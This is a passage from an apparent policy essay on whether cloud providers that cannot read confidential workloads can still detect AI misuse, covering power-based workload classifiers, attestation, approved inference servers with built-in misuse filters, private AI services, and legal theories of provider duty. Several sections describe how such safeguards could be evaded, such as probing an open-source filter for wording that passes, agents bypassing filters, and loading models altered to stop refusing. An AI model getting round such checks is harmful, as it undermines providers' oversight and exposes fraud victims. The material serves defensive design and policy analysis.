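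Splitting a job among several providers can also defeat a filter based on size, unless somebody adds up the pieces.

### Monitoring confidential machines

Nearly all of this evidence comes from ordinary machines or simulations. In confidential mode, the chip's performance counters are off and the provider's remote-management tools cannot reach customer data, so the provider would probably lose most of the nine readings that Rahman and Tajdari used. It can still measure electricity use from outside.

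Confidential mode usually leaves a GPU's average power draw almost unchanged, but Asad and Grunseid found that it cut the draw from 687 to 543 watts with a smaller model and a standard version of the serving software, because the GPU kept having to wait for data. Those pauses could mislead a classifier trained only on data from machines without confidential mode.

A provider could deal with this by running its own training and inference jobs in confidential mode and fitting the classifier to them, without any customer data. Outside measurement will therefore probably still work on confidential machines, though none of these studies tested a workload classifier in confidential mode.

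The sensors may also be awkward to install. Gargiulo and Kulp tested an H200 card with its own power cable, but the GPUs in most eight-chip servers plug into a shared board, so a provider might have to measure a whole server at once. None of the experiments with cable sensors covered more than one GPU.

### Type of work and type of harm

Even a perfect classifier would identify only the kind of work a customer is doing. That is useful for rules that depend on the kind or amount of work, such as a reporting threshold for training or the exemption for recommenders, but most harmful uses of AI break other kinds of rules.

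A chatbot that impersonates bank staff and a real bank's chatbot might run the same model on the same chips, for users who write messages of about the same length. The two services would then draw similar amounts of power and send similar amounts of data. The only important difference would be in what the chatbots say, which the provider cannot read.

An operator in Taiwan used 12 AI agents to attack hundreds of organisations, but a software company might also run 12 agents all day to look for weaknesses in its own products. If the attacker's agents connected to their targets directly from the rented machines, the provider might notice them contacting hundreds of unfamiliar addresses. This is ordinary network security, which works whether or not AI is involved. If the agents connected through another company's servers, the provider would see only a steady stream of encrypted traffic.

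The amount of computing a customer uses is also a weak indicator of how much harm they do. A fraudster can do a lot of damage with one machine, while a weather model might occupy thousands of chips for a month.

Usage patterns are more helpful when they change. The drug-discovery start-up in Tallinn said it would predict how candidate drugs bind to proteins. That work would probably run in large batches and exchange little data with the internet. When the founder's friend starts running the fake bank chatbot on the same machines, thousands of short messages start coming and going at all hours. The provider then has good reason to ask what changed, even if everything is encrypted. The founder may reply that the company has launched an online service for chemists, and the provider would have to check whether that service exists.

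### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A large provider can learn about its customers from contracts, support requests, internal messages and employees who remember conversations, as well as from meters and bills. Microsoft reviewed its dealings with the Israeli Ministry of Defense twice in 2025 and came to different conclusions. The second review relied on records like these instead of the ministry's content.

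Microsoft (2025) announced the result of the earlier review in May. After interviewing dozens of employees, examining documents and hiring an outside firm, it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that the ministry had broken its terms of service. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on government cloud services from other companies.

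In August, the *Guardian* published its report about stored phone calls. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* identifies the military unit involved as Unit 8200, which handles signals intelligence. Microsoft said the *Guardian* report contained "additional and precise allegations" and brought in the law firm Covington & Burling. Within six weeks, Smith announced that the company had disabled some of the ministry's services, based on records such as the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands.

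At least some of the records were probably there during the earlier review, but this time the investigators had a specific claim to check. A defence ministry storing a lot of data in Europe would not look odd unless someone had alleged that the data were recordings of civilians' phone calls. This suggests that usage records are better for testing an allegation than for discovering misuse. A provider that cannot read its customers' data therefore has good reason to take complaints from outsiders seriously.

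The records were enough for Microsoft to act on, even though they did not prove what the ministry had stored. A company can stop serving a customer on weaker evidence than a court would need to punish that customer.

Few customers leave a provider with as many records as the ministry did. It bought professional services from Microsoft as well as storage, and after the attacks of 7 October 2023 it asked for emergency help, which Microsoft approved in some cases and refused in others. Someone who rents two chips with a credit card leaves little more than billing and login records.

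## Can attestation show that a hidden workload is permitted?

Usage patterns may show that a customer is running a chatbot, but not whether it belongs to a bank or to a fraudster posing as one. Attestation gives the provider different evidence, a signed hardware report that lists the hardware, firmware and software a protected environment started with. The provider can use this report to identify a program without seeing the data inside.

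### From fingerprint to key

Suppose the model-hosting firm runs its server on a confidential virtual machine. A hospital wants to be sure that it is sending patient records to that server, and not to an altered copy that keeps them. The general procedure comes from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. Here it would go roughly like this:

1. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint (a hash) of the first software it loads. Changing one character of the software would produce a completely different fingerprint. Each layer of software then fingerprints the next before starting it, up to the firm's own program.
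2. The hospital's computer sends a random number that nobody could have predicted.
3. The processor puts the fingerprints and the random number into a report. It signs the report with a key that the chip maker vouches for. The random number stops the firm from replaying an old report.
4. A verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with reference values, which are the fingerprints of software that somebody has already approved.
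5. If everything matches, the hospital releases what it was holding back. It encrypts the records so that only this environment can open them. A model's owner can release the key to encrypted weights in the same way.

The GPU produces a separate report. According to Gu and colleagues, an NVIDIA GPU's report covers the chip's identity, firmware and security settings. It doesn't identify the model the chip is running.

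A report also describes the machine at only one moment. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces a report. The hospital can ask for a new report every hour, but a change could still go undetected until the next one.

### Turning the check around

Attestation normally reassures the customer about the provider. Google Cloud, for example, gives developers software that lets an app confirm it has reached an authorised server before it sends a prompt. If the provider wants to check the customer instead, it needs something it can withhold from a customer who doesn't pass the check.

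A cloud company could start each confidential machine with a connection only to the verifier, and open the rest of the network once the attestation report matched. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a router admits only devices whose software passes a check.

In one respect, a provider is better placed than the hospital to verify attestation reports. The hardware protections are weakest against someone who can physically attack the machine, and a tenant normally can't. A tenant might extract a signing key from a chip it owns elsewhere and use it to forge a report, but the provider can keep a list of its own chips and reject reports from any others. A regulator checking a provider is in a weaker position, because the provider has physical access to the machines.

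An independent verifier could check the hosting firm's server for the cloud company and issue a signed result, which the firm would show to any cloud company it rents from. Birkholz and colleagues compare this to a passport. In their alternative, which resembles an employer's background check, the cloud company forwards the server's report to the verifier and gets an answer back. Either way, the cloud company can learn that the software is approved without receiving the firm's code.

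### An approved server with a built-in filter

Suppose the cloud company rents confidential machines only to customers who run an approved inference server. The hosting firm writes a server that checks every question and answer with a misuse filter and refuses whatever the filter flags. The server encrypts the answers it returns to users. It can send the cloud company only alerts, each containing an account code, a category such as "fraud" and the time.

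An auditor who approves the source code also has to check the compiled file, because the firm could have compiled a different program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) recommends reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. The auditor compiles the code independently, and the resulting file's fingerprint goes on the approved list.

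A user asks the model to pose as a bank's security department. The filter checks the request inside the protected environment, blocks it and sends an alert. The cloud company phones the hosting firm, which knows whose account it is, and neither company has read the conversation.

The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic also shows how such a check could fail. They want the protected program to be a general loader that can decrypt and run many different models, so its fingerprint would be the same whether it loaded a model that refuses to help criminals or one modified to stop refusing. An approved server would therefore need to contain the permitted model's fingerprint and check the model against it before loading. They also warn that an attacker may run an old version with a known flaw, so the list must drop versions as people find flaws in them.

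#### How well would the filter work?

The closest working example is in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026). They put the program that controls an AI agent and its safety filter inside a protected environment on Amazon's cloud. The agent's developer can then prove to users that the filter checked a response, without revealing the agent's design. In simulated attacks, verification caught every attempt to change the filter's code, the attestation report or the response.

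Responses took 25 to 38% longer than on an ordinary machine, and producing each report added about a tenth of a second. The machine cost about 19 cents an hour instead of 1 cent, or 18.5 times as much, because the protected environment needed more memory. Another 18 cents an hour would add less than 1% to the cost of an eight-GPU server at the earlier hypothetical price of $4 per chip-hour. Running the filter could cost more, because a server that may send out only alerts would have to run the filter model inside the protected environment. Jin and colleagues sent text to an outside service that ran the model.

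The filter's accuracy is a bigger problem. In their tests, a filter called Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of unsafe content and wrongly flagged 11% of safe content. Suppose the hosting firm handles 100,000 requests, of which 1% are unsafe. The filter would catch 540 of the 1,000 unsafe requests but also flag 10,890 safe ones:

540 ÷ (540 + 10,890) ≈ 5%

So about 19 in 20 alerts would be wrong. The cloud company could wait until one account had set off many alerts, since 100 safe messages would cause about 11 alerts and 100 unsafe ones about 54. But the errors are unlikely to be random. For example, a novelist writing about bank fraud might repeatedly trigger the filter with safe messages.

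Better filters exist for narrower purposes. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. At that rate, the 99,000 safe requests would produce about 50 false alerts. But fraud is harder to filter, because a request to write a polite message from a bank is usually innocent.

Jin and colleagues say that their system does not prove an agent safe. Anyone can study an open-source filter, so a malicious developer could look for wording that gets past it. They also warn that an agent allowed to run commands inside the environment might bypass the filter. To prevent this, they suggest letting developers add only text instructions after the environment starts.

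### A virtual machine that can run anything

The drug-discovery start-up in Tallinn needs more freedom than that because its engineers install new programs every week. It rents a general-purpose confidential virtual machine that starts with a standard copy of Linux. The cloud company asks for an attestation report, and everything in it is correct.

Four months later, the founder's friend downloads a chatbot program and an open-weight model. The fingerprint of the starting software doesn't change, so a new report looks the same as the old one. The cloud company learns only that its customer started Linux, which it had probably already assumed.

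Some systems can also fingerprint each program as it loads. The cloud company would then need reference values for thousands of programs in many versions, plus every new script the start-up's engineers wrote. Even a complete list would not show what the programs were being used for, because the friend might use the same program and model as a real bank, with different instructions.

| What the provider wants to know | Approved server | General virtual machine |
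|---|---|---|
| Is the environment genuine? | Yes | Yes |
| What did it start with? | The server and its filter | An operating system |
| Can the customer add programs? | No, if the server prevents it | Yes |
| Which model is running? | The approved one, if the server checks | Unknown |
| Is a request harmful? | The filter's guess | Unknown |
| What will the user do with the answer? | Unknown | Unknown |

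Attestation is therefore most useful when the approved software blocks anything else from running. For a recommender system, an attestation report from such software would be better evidence than a customer's signature that the exemption in the November export rule applies.

### What private AI services do about misuse

Several technology companies already run services in which they write the software but try to make themselves unable to read users' requests. The best documented is the system behind Apple's cloud AI features, which Apple describes in *Private Cloud Compute*. An iPhone sends a request only to servers whose software fingerprints appear in a public log. The servers run only programs that Apple has approved, and nobody can add code while a server is running. The servers have no remote login or general-purpose logging, and they delete each request after answering it.

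Since the summer of 2026, Apple has also been running new AI workloads in Google's data centres, which makes Google a blind provider. Apple says in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it keeps complete control of the software and that its devices will trust only software it has approved. Apple also promises to publish the software for inspection, so Google doesn't have to take it entirely on trust. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple is keeping its own servers as well.

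Apple's main measure against abuse is a single-use credential, which shows that a request is valid without revealing who sent it. An outside company also relays the traffic to hide the user's internet address. Apple doesn't say in either post how it would detect a harmful request or what it would do about one. Because of this design, Apple would have little to search if the police brought it a fraudulent message that its service had written.

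Google has a similar service for its phones. In Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the company describes how it limits use without knowing who the user is:

- One server checks that a phone is genuine and hasn't asked for too many tokens. It then signs a token without being able to see it.
- The phone shows the token when it sends a request. The system can tell that the signature is good, but not which phone received it.

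This can stop someone from flooding the service. It can't easily ban a user for asking something harmful, because the phone's identity and the content of its requests never reach the same server. Google's brief doesn't discuss harmful requests.

*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review Google commissioned from the security company NCC Group, describes "AI Safety Modules" that check answers inside protected environments. The modules look for breaches of Google's policies and for copyrighted content. This is a commercial example of a filter reading text that the company's own staff are not supposed to see. The review concerned privacy and security, so it does not establish how often the filter is right.

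Meta's Private Processing, which The Hacker News (2025) groups with the Apple and Google services, handles AI requests from WhatsApp. Meta's published design also uses anonymous credentials to confirm that requests come from genuine WhatsApp apps. These credentials restrict who can connect but don't by themselves detect a real user with bad intentions.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic focus on preventing one party from stealing another's data or model, and don't discuss preventing misuse by customers. But in their design the service provider checks the protected program at launch, and a provider could also check for an approved filter then.

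Misuse is probably a smaller risk in these phone services than at a general hosting firm, because Apple, Google and Meta choose both the model and the features. A hosting firm that lets customers run their own models has much less control, and anonymous credentials would also remove the account names it now has.

### Proving one fact about a hidden workload

A customer may be willing to prove one fact about its workload without running somebody else's server. In an attested audit, an auditor's tests and a developer's model go into the same protected environment, which runs the tests and signs the score without revealing the model to the auditor or the questions to the developer. Users can later check that they are talking to the model that passed. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a version of Meta's Llama model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation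 Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies a related idea to AI that helps judge funding applications.

An audit shows only how a model behaved on the tests. A model that can find weaknesses in software might pass because its owner says it will defend hospitals, and then help a customer attack a hospital. Tools for proving how a developer trained a model are also immature. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists one, AICert, but warns that it was still under development in August 2025 and unfit for production use.

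#### Building the check into the chip

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes building checks into the chip itself. A chip might securely count its operations and report the total, which a provider can't get from a power meter. Encrypted links could limit how many chips a customer connects, making a large training run difficult whatever software the customer used. A chip could also be made to work only with a current licence.

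These mechanisms avoid the problem of the general virtual machine because they don't depend on recognising a program. They would help most in enforcing rules about the amount of computing, and would hardly help against a fraudster who needs only one chip. O'Gara and colleagues, who drew their ideas from a 2024 workshop, list tampering, surveillance, cost and the long lead time for new hardware as open problems. Most chips already in data centres would lack the new parts.

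#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. Your friend hides them behind their back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You say whether they swapped. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After enough correct answers, your friend is convinced but hasn't learned what colour either ball is.

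A customer could similarly prove that an approved model produced a certain answer, without revealing the question or the model's weights. The proof would rely on mathematics, so nobody would have to trust a chip maker's signature. But producing it takes a great deal of computation. A 2024 system called zkLLM took just under 15 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed one input correctly, when the processing itself normally takes less than a second. Training is harder still to prove. Kaizen, another 2024 system, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. Newer systems are probably faster, but they would need to be thousands of times faster to suit a busy chatbot. Jin and colleagues call the overhead prohibitive and treat attestation as the efficient alternative.

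Even if proofs were faster to compute, a customer could prove that it ran an approved model without proving that it ran nothing else. To rule out a hidden second job, the provider would have to know that the proven work used all of the chips' capacity, and power readings are too imprecise to show this.

#### Auditing an encrypted request

The filter could also work on encrypted text. Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks*, test this for AI agents that send emails or change files. The user's software turns a proposed action into a list of numbers and encrypts the list. An outside auditor compares the encrypted list with examples of unsafe actions and returns an encrypted score. The user's software decrypts the score and, if it is too high, blocks the action.

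One comparison with 16 examples took only 0.176 seconds because the auditor measures similarity and doesn't run a language model. On 1,252 test actions, the system had an F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect and both missed cases and false alarms lower the score.

The system would work well for a company worried about its own agent's mistakes. It would do little against a criminal, who controls the software that decrypts the score and can ignore the result. A provider could require that software to run in an attested environment, but then an ordinary filter could run there too.

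### Screening DNA orders in secret

Biology has a system for screening concealed data that already works on real orders. Companies that make DNA for laboratories want to avoid supplying the genes of a dangerous virus. Their customers' sequences may be trade secrets, and a public list of dangerous sequences could help a terrorist. SecureDNA, a free non-profit service, conceals both:

1. The DNA company's software cuts an order into short overlapping pieces, as small as 30 DNA letters.
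2. It disguises each piece and sends it to several key servers. Each server applies its part of a secret key without seeing the piece.
3. The software removes the disguise, which leaves a scrambled code for each piece.
4. A database holds the codes of dangerous sequences, scrambled with the same key. If a code matches, the company stops the order.

SecureDNA's developers reported in 2024 that they had tested the system on 67 million DNA letters from orders placed with companies in the United States, Europe and China. A laboratory with permission to work on a dangerous virus can present a certificate that exempts its orders for that virus.

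SecureDNA hides the order from the screening service, but the DNA company still reads it to make the DNA, so it can refuse to make anything that hasn't passed. A blind compute provider can't do this check itself because it does the customer's work without reading the order. Attested software could take the DNA company's place by reading the request and stopping if it hasn't passed, but the provider would then depend on the approved server again.

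Matching is also easier for DNA than for AI. A virus stops working if someone changes its genes too much, so a list of known sequences and likely variants can catch many attempts. Changing one weight in a banned AI model gives the file a new fingerprint but barely affects the model's behaviour. A request for help with fraud can be worded in even more ways. Secret matching could find exact copies of known illegal images or stolen files, but for most misuse of AI a provider would need a filter that classifies content, which would make some errors.

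### Who writes the approved list?

If the cloud company decides which software to approve, it can favour its own products. A large provider might approve its own inference server in a day and a rival's in three months. A government list of approved software would reduce that conflict of interest but might be slower. Popular inference programs change every few weeks, sometimes to fix security holes, so a slow approval process could leave customers running software with known flaws. Jin and colleagues would prefer researchers and developers to settle which filters count as good practice, through shared tests and attempts to break the filters. That could produce better standards, but somebody would still have to decide when to remove a version that thousands of customers depend on.

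Customers would lose some freedom under any of these arrangements. A researcher who studies why models help with cyberattacks may need to switch the filter off. A small company may have a better server than the approved ones but can't afford to have it audited. These restrictions are easier to defend for a narrow service that rarely changes than for all confidential computing.

A filter could also be used beyond its original purpose. With only a small change, a server that reports fraud could report political speech. Critics raised a similar concern in 2021, when Apple announced a plan to check iPhone photos for known images of child abuse before they were uploaded to its cloud. They warned that governments would demand searches for other material, and Apple dropped the plan the following year.

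Attestation offers some protection here, because changing the filter changes its fingerprint. If the provider had to publish every approved version, as Apple does with its server software, outsiders could notice the change. This works only if the fingerprint covers the filter's rules as well as its program. If the program downloaded its list of forbidden topics separately, the list could change without changing the fingerprint.

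Publishing the filter also helps criminals practise against it. The provider could show it only to auditors, but then customers would have to trust the auditors about what the filter reports. Publication seems the better choice for a filter that reads everybody's private requests, even if it then catches fewer skilled criminals.

Every version of this scheme also depends on the companies that make the chips and on the software that checks the chips' signatures. Gu and colleagues could not determine which of two components in NVIDIA's H100 signs its reports, because the company's patents and a presentation gave different accounts. Anderson and colleagues found a function in Google's checking software that reported success if no attestation had succeeded. This should not happen in normal use, but they recommended that the function fail instead.

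Apple bases its most sensitive checks on at least two independent suppliers so that it depends less on any one of them. It also keeps a permanent record of the Google hardware it uses. InfoQ reports that the certificate company DigiCert is offering attestation separate from Google's own. These precautions protect against one dishonest or compromised company. They are less reassuring to a government that distrusts the United States, where Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all based. A European regulator might accept these companies' signatures, but Chinese authorities probably wouldn't rely on them to verify an agreement with the United States.

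## Should blindness reduce a provider's duties or increase them?

Attestation helps only with customers who agree to run software that somebody else has approved. Many will refuse, some for good reasons, and the provider will remain unable to see what they run. Lawmakers could require less of that provider than of one that can see workloads, require more, or impose different duties.

### Arguments for lighter duties

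Roman law held that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. By that principle, a provider that cannot decrypt the data on a confidential machine has no duty to read it. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition), a trade group, made a related complaint about the Commerce Department's draft rule on foreign customers. It argued that because anyone online might be foreign, a provider would have to check everyone to be confident of finding the foreigners. It wanted providers to be allowed to rely on what customers themselves certified about the AI models those customers were training.

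A provider that cannot see what a machine is running can still answer complaints about it and switch it off, so the Roman maxim that no one is obliged to do the impossible does not excuse it from those duties. The maxim also does not always excuse people who put themselves in a position where they cannot act. In 1956 New York's highest court allowed the prosecution of a driver who had killed four children during an epileptic seizure. He could not have steered during the seizure, but he knew he was prone to them and could have chosen not to drive.

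Some companies argue that basic infrastructure should be neutral. In August 2022 Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, compared itself to a telephone company, which doesn't cut off a customer for saying hateful things. Three days later it blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users harassed people and published their addresses, because it saw an immediate threat to human life. The large cloud companies take a milder position. Lu explains that under their shared responsibility model, the provider secures the infrastructure and customers secure their own applications and data. This model divides security work but doesn't settle who should respond to a crime. Neutrality is a good reason not to judge customers' lawful opinions, but it doesn't do much to justify serving a customer after strong evidence of fraud.

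Encryption also protects customers from thieves and governments, and heavy duties might weaken that protection. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a US civil-liberties group, supported the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American machines. But it warned that identity records could expose journalists and dissidents, and would make providers attractive targets for hackers. Foreign customers might move to less secure services, which criminals could abuse more easily. ITIF, a technology think tank, likewise accepted the goal in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), but expected the rules to be ineffective and to weaken US cloud companies. In *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024), the Consumer Choice Center also warned of a threat to free speech. All three objected to identity checks, the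 usual substitute for inspection, so their objections make it harder to argue that a provider should investigate its customers instead of their content.

The cost of compliance may also favour large firms. The Commerce Department estimated that each check would cost $39. In response, the coalition cited a 2022 survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 and 31 to 210 days on each customer review. A small hosting company that opened 1,000 foreign accounts a year would pay $39,000 at the department's figure and at least $500,000 at the banks' figures. The banks' figures probably overstate the cost for cloud accounts, because a bank has to investigate where a company's money comes from. Still, a large provider can spread the cost of a checking system over millions of customers. Allison and Triolo report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google already had about two-thirds of the cloud infrastructure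 market in 2024.

Heim and colleagues expect their scheme to have little effect on competition, because it would cover only providers that can host workloads costing tens of millions of dollars or more. That seems right for a scheme with a high threshold, but small companies would have no such exemption under a rule like the Commerce Department's draft, which covered every foreign account.

The coalition also cites a 2023 report by a presidential advisory committee, which concluded that identity checks would be unlikely to reduce foreign hackers' abuse of US infrastructure. The committee's members come from industry, but the conclusion is plausible for hackers, who can use stolen identities. It is less convincing for export controls, which depend on who owns the customer.

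### Arguments for heavier duties

Hardly anyone argues outright that a provider should owe more because it is blind. Heim and colleagues come fairly close, since they want providers to have legal obligations and ethical responsibilities for the AI systems they host. But they would apply these duties to large providers in general, including those that don't sell confidential machines.

The argument for heavier duties is that the provider chose to sell confidential machines and, like the driver who knew about his seizures, could foresee that it would later be unable to act. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because confidentiality, unlike a seizure, has benefits. A hospital, for example, gains a lot from a machine that the provider's staff cannot read.

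The provider also earns money from harmful workloads, because it charges by the chip-hour whatever the customer is doing. Phone companies and van rental companies profit from misuse in the same way, and nobody expects a van rental company to search every load. Profit is a stronger argument for extra duties when the provider charges more for secrecy, or when secrecy saves it money it would otherwise spend on preventing harm.

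Finally, losing one safeguard is usually a reason to strengthen others. US fire codes require the owner of a building whose sprinklers are out of service for more than about ten hours to evacuate it or pay someone to patrol for fires. Similarly, a provider that can no longer inspect workloads might owe more care in choosing its customers. However, encryption also protects customers, even as it removes a protection for people they might harm. A rule based only on the loss of inspection would treat a hospital's security as a defect.

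### When is it wrong not to know?

Philosophers of law have long discussed people who avoid finding things out. Luban's *Contrived Ignorance* (1999) describes how criminal defence lawyers rarely ask a client whether he did it. They ask what evidence the police have, and cut him off if he seems eager to confess.

In a later chapter with the same title, Luban (2007) describes a law firm that spent nearly ten years closing loans for two businessmen, unaware that the men had forged the leases they used as collateral. Their accountant discovered the fraud and wrote a detailed warning. When the accountant's lawyer tried to deliver it, the firm's lead partner didn't want to see it and wanted the accountant to take it back. The two clients accounted for more than half of the firm's billings.

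A compute provider that deletes complaints unread is refusing information it has been sent, but one that merely sells confidential machines to everyone has no such information to refuse.

Sarch (2019), in *Criminally Ignorant*, defines wilful ignorance as seriously suspecting that something is true and deliberately failing to take "reasonably available steps" to find out. Sarch's article *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (2017) bases the blame on a duty of reasonable investigation. *Review of Criminally Ignorant* explains that such a duty is conditional. Someone who suspects that a pair of trainers is stolen has to find out more, but nobody has to investigate every pair of trainers.

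Under this account, a provider has no general duty to search its customers' workloads. If it suspects a customer, it must investigate by whatever means it has, such as phoning the customer or checking who owns it. Decrypting the machine isn't reasonably available, so failing to do it isn't wilful ignorance. Sarch adds that the level of suspicion required may depend on how much harm is at stake, so a provider would have to act on weaker evidence when the customer has 800 chips than when it has one.

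In Sarch's view, someone who strongly suspects a crime but can't investigate, and who makes no effort to stay ignorant, is not wilfully ignorant but is reckless if they go ahead anyway. A blind provider's inability to inspect a workload excuses it from investigating, but it still has to decide whether to carry on. If it has good evidence that a hidden chatbot is robbing pensioners, it may have no way to confirm it, but it can stop renting out the machine.

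In *Willfully Blind for Good Reason*, Hellman (2009) asks whether the decision to stay blind was justified. A defence lawyer who suspects his client of lying may be right not to find out, and so may a doctor who suspects a patient of exaggerating her pain, because both jobs depend on trust. A provider can make a similar argument for not looking at patients' records or a company's unpublished model. But the argument covers only secrets that need protecting, so it doesn't justify a cloud company in not knowing who owns a hospital it serves.

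Hellman and Luban would probably disagree about a provider whose internal emails show that it introduced encryption to save money on compliance, although its customers did need encryption. Hellman judges blindness by whether good reasons for it exist, even if they weren't the person's motive. Luban is harsher on the person he calls a fox, who plans to do wrong and arranges not to know in order to have a defence. Hellman's test seems better for judging a whole product, since a hospital is equally safe whatever the provider's motives were, while Luban's seems better for judging how the provider treats one suspicious account.

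Large companies can also be ignorant because their departments don't share information. Sarch argues that when employees culpably keep their colleagues ignorant, the law may treat the company as if it knew. For example, a sales team might know that a customer's engineers all work in Shanghai and leave this out of the file it sends to the export-control team.

The philosopher Holly Smith (1983) separates the act that makes someone ignorant from the harm they later do without knowing it. People disagree about whether such ignorance excuses the later harm fully, partly or not at all, but even those who would excuse it fully can blame the person for the earlier act. A regulator could likewise penalise a provider for selling the use of 800 chips whose workloads it could not see without asking who the customer was, even if the customer turned out to be harmless. The failure to ask would also be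 easier to prove than what the provider suspected months later.

These theories are about blame, but a duty doesn't have to depend on blame. For example, a restaurant has to keep its fridge cold even if its food has never made anyone sick.

### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply?

Legal economists often argue that the duty to prevent a harm should fall on whoever could do so at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970).

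Whether blindness should reduce or increase a provider's duties depends on the harm. If a Chinese-owned company wants 800 H100s, the provider or reseller that deals with it can ask about its owners in a few emails. If someone uses a hosting firm's model to impersonate a bank, the firm can close that account in minutes after reading the requests, unless it has also made itself unable to read them. The cloud company whose machines run the model would have to switch off a whole machine and might interrupt hundreds of innocent users. The bank may be able to help with less effort than either company, by looking for its imitators and warning its customers.

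If the duty to prevent harm falls on whoever can do so most cheaply, a provider can escape it by making prevention more expensive. Suppose a cloud company can investigate a suspicious workload for $500, then moves everything onto confidential machines, where investigating costs $50,000 and usually fails. The company is no longer the cheapest preventer, so its duty would disappear.

The comparison should therefore start before the provider decides what to sell. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed putting liability on whoever can best compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and act on the result. When workloads are hidden, that is often the provider, since it designs the service and sets the price. But it knows little about how much a customer needs secrecy, and the customer has an incentive to exaggerate. The cost of prevention must also include any damage it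 causes, such as a leak of thousands of passports.

### When an exemption makes blindness profitable

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how much the wording of a duty can matter. Each customer rents one eight-GPU machine for a year at the earlier hypothetical price of $4 per chip-hour, which comes to about $280,000.

- A new law requires the provider to inspect workloads it is able to read, which costs $5,000 per customer.
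- Confidential mode costs the provider $3,000, or about 1% of the rent. That is near the low end of the measured slowdowns.
- A games studio would pay $1,000 extra for secrecy, and a hospital would pay $10,000.

The provider's gain from moving a customer onto a confidential machine is:

gain = extra payment − $3,000 + $5,000 saved on inspection − cost of any duty on hidden machines

If the law exempts blind providers, the last item is zero, and moving the studio earns the provider $1,000 − $3,000 + $5,000 = $3,000. The provider therefore makes the switch to avoid the inspections, even though secrecy costs three times what it is worth to the studio.

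| Duty on hidden machines | Gain from moving the studio | Gain from moving the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| None | +$3,000 | +$12,000 |
| Other checks costing $4,000 | −$1,000 | +$8,000 |
| Other checks costing $5,000, the same as inspection | −$2,000 | +$7,000 |
| Very heavy checks costing $20,000 | −$17,000 | −$8,000 |

Under either of the two middle duties, the studio stays on an ordinary machine and the hospital gets a confidential one. The provider no longer saves enough on compliance to hide workloads that don't need hiding. The heaviest duty also keeps the studio on an ordinary machine, but it drives out the hospital, which had a good reason for wanting secrecy.

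Matching the costs isn't quite enough, because the checks may not work equally well. Suppose an average customer causes $1,000 of harm a year with inspection, $3,000 with the $4,000 set of other checks and $8,000 with neither. An architect who would pay $3,000 for secrecy is now worth moving to a hidden machine, since the provider gains $1,000 under the $4,000 duty. But outsiders suffer another $2,000 of harm, so everyone together is $1,000 worse off. A fee of $2,000 on each hidden machine, or liability for the additional harm, would correct this. That supports a somewhat heavier burden on blind providers, but only in proportion to the protection lost.

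The model does not account for fraudsters, who might also pay $10,000 for secrecy. The provider therefore cannot use willingness to pay to tell customers who need protection from those who want to conceal fraud. An exemption could also attract more fraudsters, because they would know that nobody was checking.

The model also assumes a duty to inspect, which providers do not generally have today. Giving up the ability to see workloads saves a provider very little under the November 2026 export rule, which mostly requires it to know about owners and chip counts. Providers would have a serious financial incentive to do so if lawmakers required inspections but excused anyone who couldn't perform them. Because confidential mode costs so little, even a modest saving could persuade a provider to use it.

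### Changing the kind of duty

A third position is that blindness should change a provider's duties. The provider would inspect less content, but know more about its customers, keep better records and be ready to suspend customers. Heim and colleagues propose something close to this, since their scheme relies mainly on information that providers can collect without reading customers' code or data.

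Shipping companies have worked in much this way for years. A container ship carries thousands of sealed containers, and the crew cannot open them all. Since 2003 US customs has enforced a rule that carriers must send details of each container's cargo 24 hours before loading it at a foreign port. Customs rejects vague entries such as "general cargo" and can order the carrier not to load a suspicious container. Under a similar rule for compute, a description like "general AI work" would be too vague. But some customers would lie about their workloads, as shippers sometimes do about their cargo.

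How well these measures substitute for inspection depends on the misuse. Export rules can be enforced mostly through ownership checks, so the provider loses little by not seeing the content. For fraud, inspection might have caught a fraudulent chatbot before it reached anyone, while records and a power to suspend mostly help after a victim has complained. Lawmakers who choose the substitute should acknowledge that they are accepting some extra victims to protect privacy.

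Keeping records also has to remain separate from sending them to the government. The Center for Democracy & Technology points out that many cloud companies fall under the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 US law on customers' data. The Act generally bars them from giving the government a customer's name, address or payment details without a subpoena, court order or warrant. The government may need a court order to get records of internet addresses. The group therefore considered the Commerce Department's proposed reports on AI training illegal, but it had no such legal objection to the record keeping. Lu thinks the Constitution probably permits reports on computing use, but those reports could still violate the Act. Unless Congress changes it, the easier course is to have providers keep records and release them when an investigator has the required subpoena, order or warrant.

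### When does the substitute become unfair?

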